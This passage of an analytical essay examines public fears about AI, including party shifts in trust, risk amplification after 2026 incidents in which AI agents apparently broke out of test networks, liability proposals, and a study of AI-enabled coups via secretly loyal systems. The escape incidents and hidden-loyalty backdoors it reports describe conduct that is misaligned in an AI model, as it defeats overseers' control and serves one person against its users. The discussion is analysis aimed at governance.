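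Neither survey asked about AI, and they took place more than three years apart, one across a whole state and the other in a very large city. Some of the difference might come from comparing city dwellers with a more rural population. But the difference is still a good reason not to assume that Korean and American hierarchists would suspect the same people.

National culture may also affect fears about accountability. Wilczek, Thäsler-Kordonouri and Eder (2024), in *Government regulation or industry self-regulation of AI?*, analysed answers from 7,855 people in ten European countries in November 2019. They used a national score for uncertainty avoidance, which measures how threatened people feel by ambiguous or unknown situations. Scores ranged from 23 in Denmark to 93 in Poland. People in countries with higher scores were more likely to worry that AI would leave them with nobody to complain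 to when something went wrong. People with this worry were more likely to want government intervention, but not more likely to think the industry could deal with the problem itself.

This is some of the best evidence that the fear that no one controls AI can lead people outside the United States to support regulation. But it doesn't test Douglas's theory, because a country's average score can't show how egalitarians and individualists within that country differ. The comparison between countries also has only ten cases, regardless of how many people responded in each country.

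### Whether AI is dividing by party

Party is a rough substitute for worldview in the United States. Egalitarians tend to lean Democratic and individualists Republican, as Borozdina and colleagues note, while hierarchists are less predictable. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Cultural vs. ideological cognition, part 1*, Kahan says his group doesn't just use ordinary political measures because worldviews explained opinions on several risks, including guns and climate change, better than ideology did. Nobody has shown that this is also true of AI.

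Republicans have overtaken Democrats in how much they trust AI. In late 2024, Rutgers found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, while confidence among all adults barely moved from 46%. Both surveys had thousands of respondents, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the reversal, although the participants came from an opt-in panel.

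The reputations of some AI companies have changed in a similar way. The Washington Times (2026) reports that in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of prominent American brands published that May, OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Two years earlier, the gap had been one point. Meta, Nvidia and X also scored higher among Republicans.

Deep values are unlikely to have changed this much in two years, but the presidency changed hands between the surveys. The Trump administration has promoted AI and reversed earlier federal oversight. The most likely explanation is that many people judged AI by the politicians and companies associated with it.

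Kahan could reply that a technology's cultural meaning changes as different groups take it up. Egalitarians may have seen AI in 2024 as a way to make decisions fairer and in 2026 as a project of the president's wealthy allies. That might be true, but a theory that can fit opposite party patterns two years apart is of limited use in forecasting the next one.

Party identity also has limits as an explanation. Early in 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. If Republicans had simply followed the president, their ratings relative to Democrats' should have been much lower for Anthropic than for OpenAI. The partisan gap for Anthropic was one point. But the ranking first included Anthropic in 2026, so no earlier score shows whether Republicans had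 changed their minds.

In a 2025 Pew Research Center poll that The Washington Times cites, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI well, compared with 36% on the Democratic side. This result also contradicts the simplest version of the cultural prediction, in which individualists fear government control of AI and Republicans therefore trust the government less than Democrats do. Many Republicans may dislike government in principle but trust it when their own party is running it. A survey that measured individualism separately from party could test this.

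These divisions concern how much people trust AI, its makers and its regulators. They are much less clear when people judge particular dangers, such as scams and superintelligence in the Clearer Thinking study. With 403 participants, that study could easily have missed a correlation with political leaning weaker than about 0.1, but it should have detected a strong one.

Suspicion of the companies' motives crosses party lines too, as the CBS News poll showed, and majorities in both parties still favour strict regulation.

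News coverage fits the prediction table more closely. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. Among American outlets, right-leaning coverage gave the most prominence to misuse by malicious people, while left-leaning coverage gave the most to social, economic and environmental harm. Hierarchists would probably share the right-leaning outlets' concerns, and egalitarians the left-leaning outlets'. But journalists chose what to cover, and the study didn't ask readers what they feared.

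### The survey that nobody has run

None of these studies both measured people's worldviews and asked them to choose between misuse and misalignment. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured worldviews but asked about the benefits, use and regulation of AI. Clearer Thinking asked about particular dangers but tested political leaning rather than worldview. Quinnipiac asked a forced-choice question but used neither of Kahan's scales. We therefore don't know whether egalitarians, for example, are more likely than hierarchists to name humans as the greater threat.

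A fairly ordinary poll could find out. Kahan's short scales have 12 questions in total, with equal numbers of statements for each side. Suppose a pollster used them to divide respondents into a more egalitarian half and a more hierarchical half, and the true gap between the halves in choosing misuse over autonomous agents was ten percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 95% level of confidence, the pollster would need about

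2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.24 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 376

people in each half. The 0.24 reflects the roughly 60–40 split among Quinnipiac respondents who chose one of the two dangers. Allowing for weighting as heavy as Annenberg's, and for people who decline to choose, the poll would need about 1,500 adults, slightly more than Quinnipiac interviewed in March.

The poll would also need to ask everyone who chose misuse whether they had in mind a criminal, a company or a government. Two groups could choose misuse equally often but fear different actors, and cultural theory makes its most distinctive predictions about whom each group fears.

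## How news, experts and incidents raise or lower particular AI fears

Cultural values change slowly, so they can't easily explain why fear of one danger rises within a few months. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) tried to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause a public outcry, while people take little interest in much deadlier ones. Its explanation allows for faster change, because most people learn about technological dangers from somebody else, and whoever passes on the news can make the danger seem greater or smaller. The paper called both effects the social amplification of risk.

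### From an event to its ripples

The process usually starts with an event, such as an accident, a leak or a worrying discovery. Information about it reaches "stations" such as the scientists who assess the risk, the body that manages it, the news media, campaign groups, and people's friends and colleagues. Each station ignores most of what it receives, interprets the rest, adds its own values and passes on a new version.

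Suppose an AI agent breaks out of its practice network. The company mentions this in one paragraph of a long technical report, which weakens the signal of danger. A journalist finds the paragraph and writes a story about an escape, which strengthens it. A reader then asks his sister, a programmer, who says that somebody set up the firewall badly. He stops worrying, but the story still frightens thousands of readers who don't know a programmer.

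Kasperson and colleagues name four features of information that can strengthen a signal: volume, disputes over the facts, drama and symbolism. Volume matters even when coverage is balanced, because reassuring stories may not cancel out frightening ones. The physicist Alvin Weinberg said it was much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. Public disputes between experts can make people doubt that anyone understands the hazard.

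People's responses to an incident have effects beyond the incident itself. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was unlikely to kill anyone, but it devastated the plant's owner, led to stricter regulation and increased opposition to nuclear power. It may also have made people more worried about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. Some of the precautions added risk. Operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutting down and restarting are the most dangerous phases of operation.

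An incident at one company can also hurt its competitors. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, French producers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, theirs included, then fell by more than a quarter. An AI company that welcomes a rival's scandal could be hurt in the same way.

Weakening, or attenuation, gets less attention, but the researchers considered it just as important. Their examples include smoking, driving without a seat belt and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Some attenuation is necessary because nobody could cope with worrying about every hazard, but it can also leave people unprotected.

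Uneven attention to risks can begin with experts. In 1984, amid alarm about contaminated food and water, the US Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on those two routes when it assessed the fumigant ethylene dibromide. The agency knew that people were also breathing in the chemical from leaded petrol, but journalists and politicians heard mainly about food and water. Something similar could happen with power concentration. None of the world's 100 largest listed companies acknowledged it as an AI risk in their public documents, so journalists who rely on those documents won't find much about it.

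### Signal value

An event's signal value is how much it seems to reveal about future dangers. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause much more alarm if people conclude that nobody understands or controls the technology.

Kasperson and colleagues give five examples of events with potentially high signal value. The last column of this table adds a comparable AI event for each.

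| Event | What people may conclude | Comparable event in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists report that chemicals are depleting the ozone layer | A new and possibly catastrophic risk has appeared | Researchers warn that AI could cause human extinction |
| Regulators or company officials resign "in conscience" | The managers are hiding the risks and can't be trusted | A researcher leaves an AI company in protest |
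| Waste spreads beyond a hazardous waste site | The managers are not in control | An agent gets out of its test network |
| Scientists dispute a study of a hazard's health effects | The experts don't understand the hazard | Researchers argue in public about the chance of extinction |
| Regulators say a contaminant in the water is a very low risk compared with others | The managers don't care about the people who will be harmed | A company compares an AI failure with everyday accidents |

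Three of the five conclusions are about the people in charge, so news of an AI escaping its test network could make people both more afraid of AI and angrier with its maker. The examples are illustrations, though, and the researchers did not measure how often people draw these conclusions.

### Applications to AI on Twitter and in South Korea

Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, cite an early application of the framework to AI, in which Neri and Cozman analysed Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018. They looked at when users began to associate AI with risk and what kind of risk they had in mind. It was mostly existential risk, which became a popular subject after the last quarter of 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end mankind. Neri and Cozman concluded that public statements by experts, rather than any actual disaster, had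 spread this image of AI.

If they are right, a station can start the process without an event. But Twitter users were not typical of the public, and someone who shares a quotation from Hawking doesn't necessarily believe it. The timing also doesn't rule out the possibility that rapid progress in AI alarmed the experts and the users separately.

Kim and Jung studied South Korea, where people rely heavily on internet portals for news. They collected 56,468 articles that mentioned generative AI and appeared on Naver, the largest portal, between January 2023 and June 2024. They also collected 68,393 comments, up to ten per article, chosen by likes minus dislikes. They then used a language model to group sentences from the articles into topics, and did the same separately for the comments.

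The largest news topics were about business, including robots, Microsoft's products and the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix. Commenters also wrote about companies, but with different concerns, such as short selling (betting that a share price will fall), game regulation and cryptocurrency losses. One commenter imagined crashing in a self-driving Tesla while wearing an Apple headset, and asked whether the driver, Tesla or Apple would be to blame.

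To compare the risks in the two sets of texts, the researchers turned each topic and each of 22 published definitions of AI risks into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then calculated the cosine similarity between a topic A and a definition B:

(A · B) ÷ (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. In the news, cybersecurity scored highest (0.576), followed by misuse (0.558). In the comments, misuse came first (0.507), just ahead of disruption to industries (0.506), and job losses ranked fourth. The South Korean government's guidelines most emphasized leaks of sensitive information and false output. Kim and Jung conclude that the news media had only a limited influence on what the public discussed.

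That conclusion is plausible, but the scores are weak support for it. The gap between first and second place in the comments is tiny, and the study's definition of misuse covers cheating and plagiarism rather than scams or weapons. The similarity scores also measure a text's subject rather than its writer's alarm, so a reassuring sentence about hacking can score as high as a frightening one. The topic groupings are imprecise too, with a comment comparing ChatGPT to *Terminator* placed under cryptocurrency. The researchers acknowledge that they had no fully objective measure of amplification, and that the articles shaped the comments beneath them.

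Some evidence suggests that audiences themselves amplify frightening stories. Kim and Jung cite a study by Schwarz of 501 of the most-viewed YouTube videos about AI, in which videos that emphasized threats to society more tended to attract more views and comments.

### Whether fear of rogue AI crowds out other fears

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that, if attention is limited, louder warnings about rogue AI might make people worry less about scams, bias or job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea, known as the distraction hypothesis, in three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

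Each participant in the main groups read five news headlines with short introductions, about either AI as a threat to humanity's existence, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

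The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Reading about existential threats raised their rating of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. It also raised their rating of AI's ability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, so it did not distract them from those harms. A June experiment with 4,800 Americans found a similar rise for existential risks (0.25 points), but the rise for immediate harms was smaller and could have been due to chance.

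The result that best fits the distraction hypothesis comes from May, when the researchers recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Participants who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of hypotheses tested, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. In June the same measure rose by 0.11 points, with a p-value of 0.45. Those two numbers imply a standard error of about 0.15, and so a 95% range of

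0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.15 ≈ −0.18 to +0.40

A drop as large as May's is well outside that range. But the June participants were all American, so the experiments can't rule out a distraction effect among Britons.

Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. This roughly matches the polls in which Americans ranked scams and misinformation above superintelligence. But Hoes and Gilardi didn't ask people to choose between human misuse and AI acting alone, and their "immediate" category includes both deepfakes, which people make deliberately, and bias, which may be unintended. Participants also read only a few headlines in a single session, and months of coverage could have a different effect.

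The experiments also can't show how governments and funders divide their attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, makes this point and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make present harms less visible. A minister with one bill to propose may have to choose which danger to address, even if voters worry about all of them.

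*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out two conditions for showing that warnings about extinction distract from present harms. The warnings must cause some change, such as greater hype and investment, and that change must draw effort away from present harms. The investment boom is a poor example, because ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the money and the warnings. Technology executives who oppose regulation while calling for self-regulation could be a better example.

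### The warnings of 2026

Events in the summer and autumn of 2026 were an unplanned test of the framework. AI agents broke into outside computers during tests, and a series of warnings followed in September. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes how an Anthropic researcher resigned, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called on leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

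On Kasperson and colleagues' account, these should have been powerful signals. The agents had left their test networks, much as waste might leave its site, and an insider had resigned on grounds of conscience. Yet the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly moved. Quinnipiac University put it at 55% in March and 53% in September. If both polls had March's margin of error of 3.3 points, the margin on the change would be

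√(3.3² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.7 points

so the true figure may have risen or fallen slightly. The large increase had come earlier. In April 2025, only 44% expected more harm than good. Over the following 11 months, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 56% to 70%.

The question about daily life may have been the wrong one for detecting an effect. Someone who finds AI useful for writing letters can still fear that it will escape human control in ten years.

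YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, fear of extinction rose by 19 points among American liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. The share of people who think AI is moving too fast may also have risen. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 59% of voters said so in a Fox News poll in January, and Ortutay and Sanders report that 64% of adults did in October. The five-point gap is weak evidence of a rise, because different pollsters put those two questions to different groups.

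| What people said | Earlier | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (US adults) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (US liberals) | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (US conservatives) | 45% (2023) | 44% |
| AI is moving too fast (US voters, then US adults) | 59% (January 2026) | 64% |

The comparison with 2023 can't show how much of the liberals' increase happened in the summer of 2026, because concern fell and then rose in between. In spring 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, and that November it found 43% (YouGov, 2023). By late 2024 the figure had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) then reported that concern had risen since March 2025, well before the testing incidents.

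In March 2026, YouGov asked Americans whether they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were, including 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans. Anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should also say yes to that question, yet September's figures for AI alone were higher, at 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives. So fear of AI probably rose between March and September, perhaps on both sides, though more on the left. The inference is shaky because party and ideology are different, and people may react more strongly to the words "artificial intelligence" than to "a technology".

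In a September Politico poll that Landymore describes, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In Jain's poll, which finished in early June, 27% of voters thought extinction likely. The difference doesn't show that fear more than doubled, because a person can see a moderate chance of something without thinking it likely. The Politico poll does suggest that many conservatives are worried too. About 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance, compared with 70% of Harris voters.

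In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising concern after the September warnings. Concern also rose in 2023, when senior AI researchers endorsed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and YouGov (2023) found a ten-point rise in the share of Britons who named AI among the most likely causes of human extinction.

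Warnings can apparently move AI up a list of threats to human survival without changing what people usually associate with it. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reports that, as Britain hosted an international AI safety summit in November 2023, 18% of respondents said AI made them think first of risks to humanity's survival, while 50% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. The figures were essentially unchanged from the previous poll.

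### Whether the warnings changed whom people blame

It is harder to tell whether the warnings changed whom people blame, because no pollster seems to have asked the same question about blame before and after them. When Quinnipiac University asked Americans in September to choose between human misuse and autonomous agents, misuse led by 19 points. The university reported no such question in March, so the lead may have been larger before the summer. If the warnings did make agents seem more threatening, misuse was still the more common fear, even while rogue agents were in the news.

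The experiment in which people read alarming articles about AI also suggests that fear can rise without people holding developers less responsible. Trust in companies may have fallen slightly. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27%, and from 30% to 20% among adults under 30. A yearly survey can't separate the effect of one summer from everything else that year.

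Frightening news about AI may affect blame differently depending on which outlet people read. On 16 September, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) combined a poll result with accusations of industry "corruption" and quoted a Democratic senator who wanted mandatory safeguards. The same day, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described similar fears but mentioned the industry only as a source of warnings.

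The warnings probably made more Americans, especially liberals, afraid of AI itself but did not change the main target of blame. The evidence is considerably better on fear than on blame.

### Objections to the framework

A sceptic could say that the framework would fit any poll result. Concern rose among liberals, so their stations must have amplified the warnings, and it stayed flat among conservatives, so theirs must have weakened them. Kasperson and colleagues partly concede the point, calling their work a "fledgling conceptual framework" and leaving open whether a full theory could ever predict particular controversies.

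The framework does, however, include factors that researchers can measure in advance, such as the volume of coverage and the amount of open dispute. If conservative outlets covered the September warnings as heavily and as dramatically as liberal ones did, the claim that conservative media attenuated them would look much weaker. Researchers can show that the framework is wrong about cases like this only if they measure the coverage separately instead of inferring it from the polls.

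Another objection is that "amplification" implies that experts know the true level of risk and the public exaggerates it. That would be a serious problem for AI, because the Delphi panel's estimates of the chance of a catastrophe had wide margins. The experts who issued the September warnings were also amplification stations themselves, with careers and companies at stake.

Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk and a separate, socially distorted one. They argue that public alarm can correct technical assessments that leave out unfairness or loss of trust. This is easy to forget because they introduce the subject as a puzzle about risks that experts consider minor. For AI, it makes more sense to compare a signal with an earlier version of itself, such as a company's report with the news story about it, or one year's poll with the next. Researchers can then report that concern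 among liberals rose 19 points, from 42% to 61%, without deciding whether either level was right.

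## Whether rules aimed at AI's controllers also protect against misalignment

In 2026 many Americans became more afraid of AI itself, but they seem to have kept blaming the companies behind it. This mismatch may not matter much for safety policy. If a law that punishes careless companies also makes their AI less likely to escape human control, people who are angry at the companies and people who fear the AI can both support it.

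The argument that one law can do both jobs has three premises:

1. Every misaligned AI system has a controller, because somebody built it and somebody chose to run it.
2. If controllers have to answer for the harm their systems cause, they will make more careful choices.
3. More careful choices make misalignment rarer or less damaging.

If all three are true, rules aimed at controllers reduce the risk of misalignment as well as misuse, and nobody has to decide whether an AI can be guilty.

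The first premise is nearly always true. Even an AI designed by another AI would run on computers that somebody pays for. But an AI may have so many controllers that it is hard to tell who is responsible. Suppose a developer publishes a model, a student abroad retrains it, and a small firm uses the student's version to build an agent that does something none of them intended. All three could have acted otherwise, and a court would have to divide the responsibility among them.

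A rule can also apply too late in an AI system's development. The agents that broke into outside computers in summer 2026 did so during testing, before any customer had used them, so a law that applied only to products on sale would not have covered them.

### Whether companies that must pay for harm take more care

The second premise relies on the economic concept of a negative externality. A company that trains a risky AI system keeps the profits, while strangers bear part of the risk. This usually leads companies to produce too much of whatever causes the risk. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil (2024) argues that tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, could correct this by making AI companies pay for the harm they cause. Unlike victims of climate change, victims of an AI system can often trace the harm to one company.

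Under existing American law, victims would have to prove negligence by identifying a reasonable precaution that the AI company failed to take and that would have prevented the injury. If an agent breaks into a bank by a route nobody had imagined, the bank's lawyers may be unable to name a test the company should have run. They also can't argue that the company should never have built the agent, because courts don't count that as a reasonable precaution.

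Weil proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm even if it was careful. American courts already apply this to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a person hit by rubble from someone else's dynamite and a person whose hand is bitten off by a neighbour's pet tiger. The tiger's owner is liable without having foreseen that particular bite, as long as they foresaw that keeping a tiger is dangerous. If courts treated AI the same way, a company would be liable if it foresaw that an unpredictable agent might do serious damage. After the summer's break-ins, a company could hardly claim that it hadn't foreseen this risk.

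Strict liability doesn't help when the damage is more than the company can pay. Imagine a company with $50 billion in assets that is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is the damage multiplied by its probability:

0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion

That is twice what the company owns. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is much smaller:

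0.01 × $50 billion = $0.5 billion

Suppose another six months of safety work would cost the company $2 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe. The work would reduce expected harm to everyone else by $50 billion, far more than its cost, but it would reduce the damages the company could expect to pay by only $0.25 billion. A company that cared only about money would release the model now.

In this example, the prospect of bankruptcy doesn't deter the company, because a 1% chance of losing everything costs it less than the safety work does. A reader who discussed Weil's proposal thought that prospect would be enough to deter a company like Meta or Google. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could pay compensation.

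### Charging companies for near misses

Weil would therefore let courts award punitive damages, which they sometimes add to compensation, after a smaller accident that resembles the feared catastrophe. The company would then pay for the risk in advance, since it could never pay for the catastrophe itself.

Suppose the company in the example also has a 50% chance of a near miss, in which an agent gets loose and does modest damage before anyone stops it. Punitive damages would have to cover the $99.5 billion of expected harm that ordinary compensation leaves out:

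$99.5 billion ÷ 0.5 = $199 billion

This is about four times the company's assets, so the company still wouldn't bear the full cost of the risk. But it would now have a one-in-two chance of losing everything. If the safety work also halved the chance of a near miss, spending $2 billion on it would save the company about $12.5 billion, so even a selfish company would do it.

But if the chance of a near miss were only 5%, halving it would save $1.25 billion. Adding the $0.25 billion saved by lowering the risk of catastrophe brings the total to $1.5 billion, which is less than the safety work would cost. Weil concedes that liability wouldn't work very well if warning shots were rare, or if the people running AI companies expected them to be.

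Companies might also learn to prevent near misses without doing much about the larger danger. For example, a developer could train its agents not to attempt the clumsy break-ins that get it sued but leave them capable of subtler ones. Weil would award punitive damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small accident also reduce the risk of the large one. This is sensible, but a court would need good evidence of how much those precautions reduce the larger risk, and for AI that evidence may not exist yet.

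Current American law is also an obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have no precedent for basing them on harm that might have happened but didn't. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change this. With a statute, companies would also know what to expect before the first accident, whereas courts have to wait for a case.

Another proposal would require companies to carry more insurance for systems with more dangerous capabilities. A company would need cover before training, based on the capabilities it expected, and again before release, based on those found in tests. This would protect the public from executives who underrate the risk, because they would also have to persuade an insurer. But insurers limit what they will pay. In the example, if the premium matched the insurer's expected payout, the policy would have to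 cover about $400 billion before the safety work saved enough in premiums to justify its $2 billion cost. Weil was still proposing this combination of strict liability, insurance and punitive damages in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

Other specialists, including Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, want liability to have a smaller role. They see tort law mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies to them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Weil's position is attractive for everyday AI accidents, since a company usually knows more about its own system than an official does. But van der Merwe and colleagues seem to be right about the worst cases, because a regulator can stop a company from running a system beforehand, and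 nobody could sue after human extinction. Even in a milder disaster, a company that had gained enough power through AI might ignore the court.

Competition weakens liability as well. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. A liability law would ease some of this pressure, because every company under it would pay for the same risks, but it would do less about pressure from rivals in other countries. A company may also accept a small chance of bankruptcy if it expects that whichever firm builds a very powerful AI first will take most of the market and that it will almost certainly decline otherwise.

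### Whether careful companies build safer AI

The third premise is easy to overlook. Weil expects liability to encourage companies to delay releases, test for longer and spend more on alignment research. But a company can't apply a safety method that nobody has invented. If researchers don't know how to make a very capable system reliable, even a very careful company can release one that turns against its users.

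Companies may also try to avoid liability instead of preventing harm, by writing contracts that shift responsibility to customers or by keeping quiet about failures. The large punitive damages that Weil proposes for near misses would make secrecy more tempting. If an agent escaped overnight and engineers caught it by morning, the company could lose everything by admitting it. Weil's scheme would therefore work much better alongside a duty to report incidents and protection for employees who reveal them.

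The argument from liability is fairly strong when misaligned systems cause harm that is frequent, traceable and small enough for their controllers to pay for. It is weak for a sudden and permanent loss of control, unless smaller failures come first and people hear about them.

### "Safe in good hands"

Blaming the people in charge of AI can also lead to the conclusion that AI would be safe in good hands. Most people think about tools this way, and few would blame a kitchen knife for a stabbing. The remedy would then be to put better people in control. The good side could try to build powerful AI before the bad side does, or a government could take control of AI from companies it doesn't trust.

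President Trump used an argument of the first kind when, as Ortutay and Sanders report, he opposed slowing down AI because China might gain an advantage. But in the October poll, about 8 in 10 American adults called keeping AI under human control highly important for the government, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. Many Americans wouldn't regard their own government as good hands either, since 67% disapproved of the president's handling of AI.

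If the danger is misalignment, no one can control AI safely yet. An honest leader whose AI doesn't do what she wants may be no better protected than a dishonest one. Racing to put the right person in charge makes this danger worse because it leaves less time for testing. The character of the person in charge still matters somewhat, because a patient developer will probably catch more faults than a reckless one, but even people with excellent intentions can move far too fast.

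### Where a coup and a misaligned AI meet

The two dangers overlap in Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), *AI-enabled coups*, which considers how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize a country. Dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. A leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal to one person wouldn't face such refusals. The leader of an AI project might also keep its best systems for private use, and use them to plan the takeover or hack military robots.

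The overlap with misalignment is clearest in what Davidson and colleagues call secret loyalties. An AI company's chief executive could have the company's systems build a hidden allegiance into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones. An army that bought one of these later systems would be using a misaligned AI, because the AI would act against the army's goals, even though it would be perfectly aligned with the chief executive's.

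An auditor can look for an AI's hidden goals without knowing whether a person planted them or they arose by accident in training. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend several precautions against both dangers, including such audits, openness about what AI systems can do, monitoring of their behaviour, and security against insiders who might tamper with training. But an audit also has to find out which orders the AI would refuse, because an auditor who checked only whether it obeyed its owner would approve an AI that was ready to help its owner overthrow the government.

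Davidson and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented story in which the American government puts all advanced AI development under one project in 2030. Its director fears that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon, so he makes every later system secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director surrounds the White House with robots and takes over. Throughout the story, he seems to believe that he can be trusted with the technology.

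Some readers of the report wondered whether preventing coups could make a takeover by AI more likely. One pointed out that if a human takeover is a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, and prevents it by ending the race, then a coup is the lesser evil whenever the chance of an AI takeover is above 10%. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a coup removes the other danger completely. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 20% without a coup and *r* after one. The coup is the lesser evil only if

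*r* + 0.1 × (1 − *r*) < 0.20

which means that *r* must be below about 11%. The coup would have to cut the danger almost in half.

That seems optimistic. As another participant replied, someone attempting a coup has to trust AI systems with enormous power and can't have many people oversee them, since most would oppose the plan. A misaligned AI could also keep the new ruler as a figurehead until it no longer needed one. Preventing coups probably doesn't make an AI takeover more likely in most cases, but it depends on the method. Extra audits should reduce both dangers. A president who prevented a coup by putting loyal allies in charge of AI companies, and then told them to hurry, could increase both.

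### The rules that Americans and Britons support

People who fear those who control AI and people who fear AI itself mostly agree about outside supervision. In the September Quinnipiac University poll, 91% of Americans said it was important to establish guardrails for AI systems, including 74% who said it was very important. 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it.

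In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents. Only 14% of respondents did not support the standards, so even if all of them had belonged to one group, a majority of that group would still have been supporters:

(52 − 14) ÷ 52 ≈ 73%

(33 − 14) ÷ 33 ≈ 58%

At least 73% of those who feared humans more and 58% of those who feared agents more must have supported independent standards. The true share is probably higher in both groups.

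The university also asked what American AI companies should do about the pace of development, and offered four options. Slowing down was the most common choice, at 47%, while 30% wanted companies to stop work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no answer.

Britons had similar preferences after the summer's break-ins, for which most of them blamed the AI company. YouGov found that 64% supported making companies legally liable for damage caused by their AI and 61% supported stricter government regulation of testing, so at least a quarter supported both. Independent audits before release had 42% support, and self-regulation by the industry had only 24%. The published summary doesn't distinguish between companies that were negligent and those that were careful but unlucky, so the 64% figure doesn't show support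 for Weil's version of liability.

Such answers could be shallow, since most people have never heard the case against AI regulation. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, addressed this by presenting arguments on both sides before asking for a verdict. It polled 1,202 adults from opt-in panels in summer 2025. One proposal would make companies pass tests before releasing AI that makes important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. Participants read five arguments for it and five against, and rated how convincing each was.

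Between 77% and 84% of participants were at least somewhat convinced by each argument for testing, and between 59% and 69% by each argument against. The most effective objection was that testing would give federal bureaucrats too much power over AI. Another 62% figure came from the argument that new rules are unnecessary because companies are already legally liable for harm. Yet 79% favoured testing in the end, so at least 41% of the sample (62 + 79 − 100) found the liability argument convincing and still wanted tests in advance.

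| Proposal | All | Republicans | Democrats | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | 79% | 84% | 81% | 63% |
| Audits of AI already in use | 78% | 82% | 78% | 65% |
| Disclosure to the government of how companies trained their AI | 74% | 77% | 76% | 61% |
| Labels on deepfakes | 80% | 83% | 81% | 65% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | 83% | 78% | 75% |

The first three proposals target faults in AI systems or in how companies make them, and the last two target people who misuse AI. Support is nearly the same for both kinds, which is good evidence that Americans who worry about misuse want more than rules against misuse.

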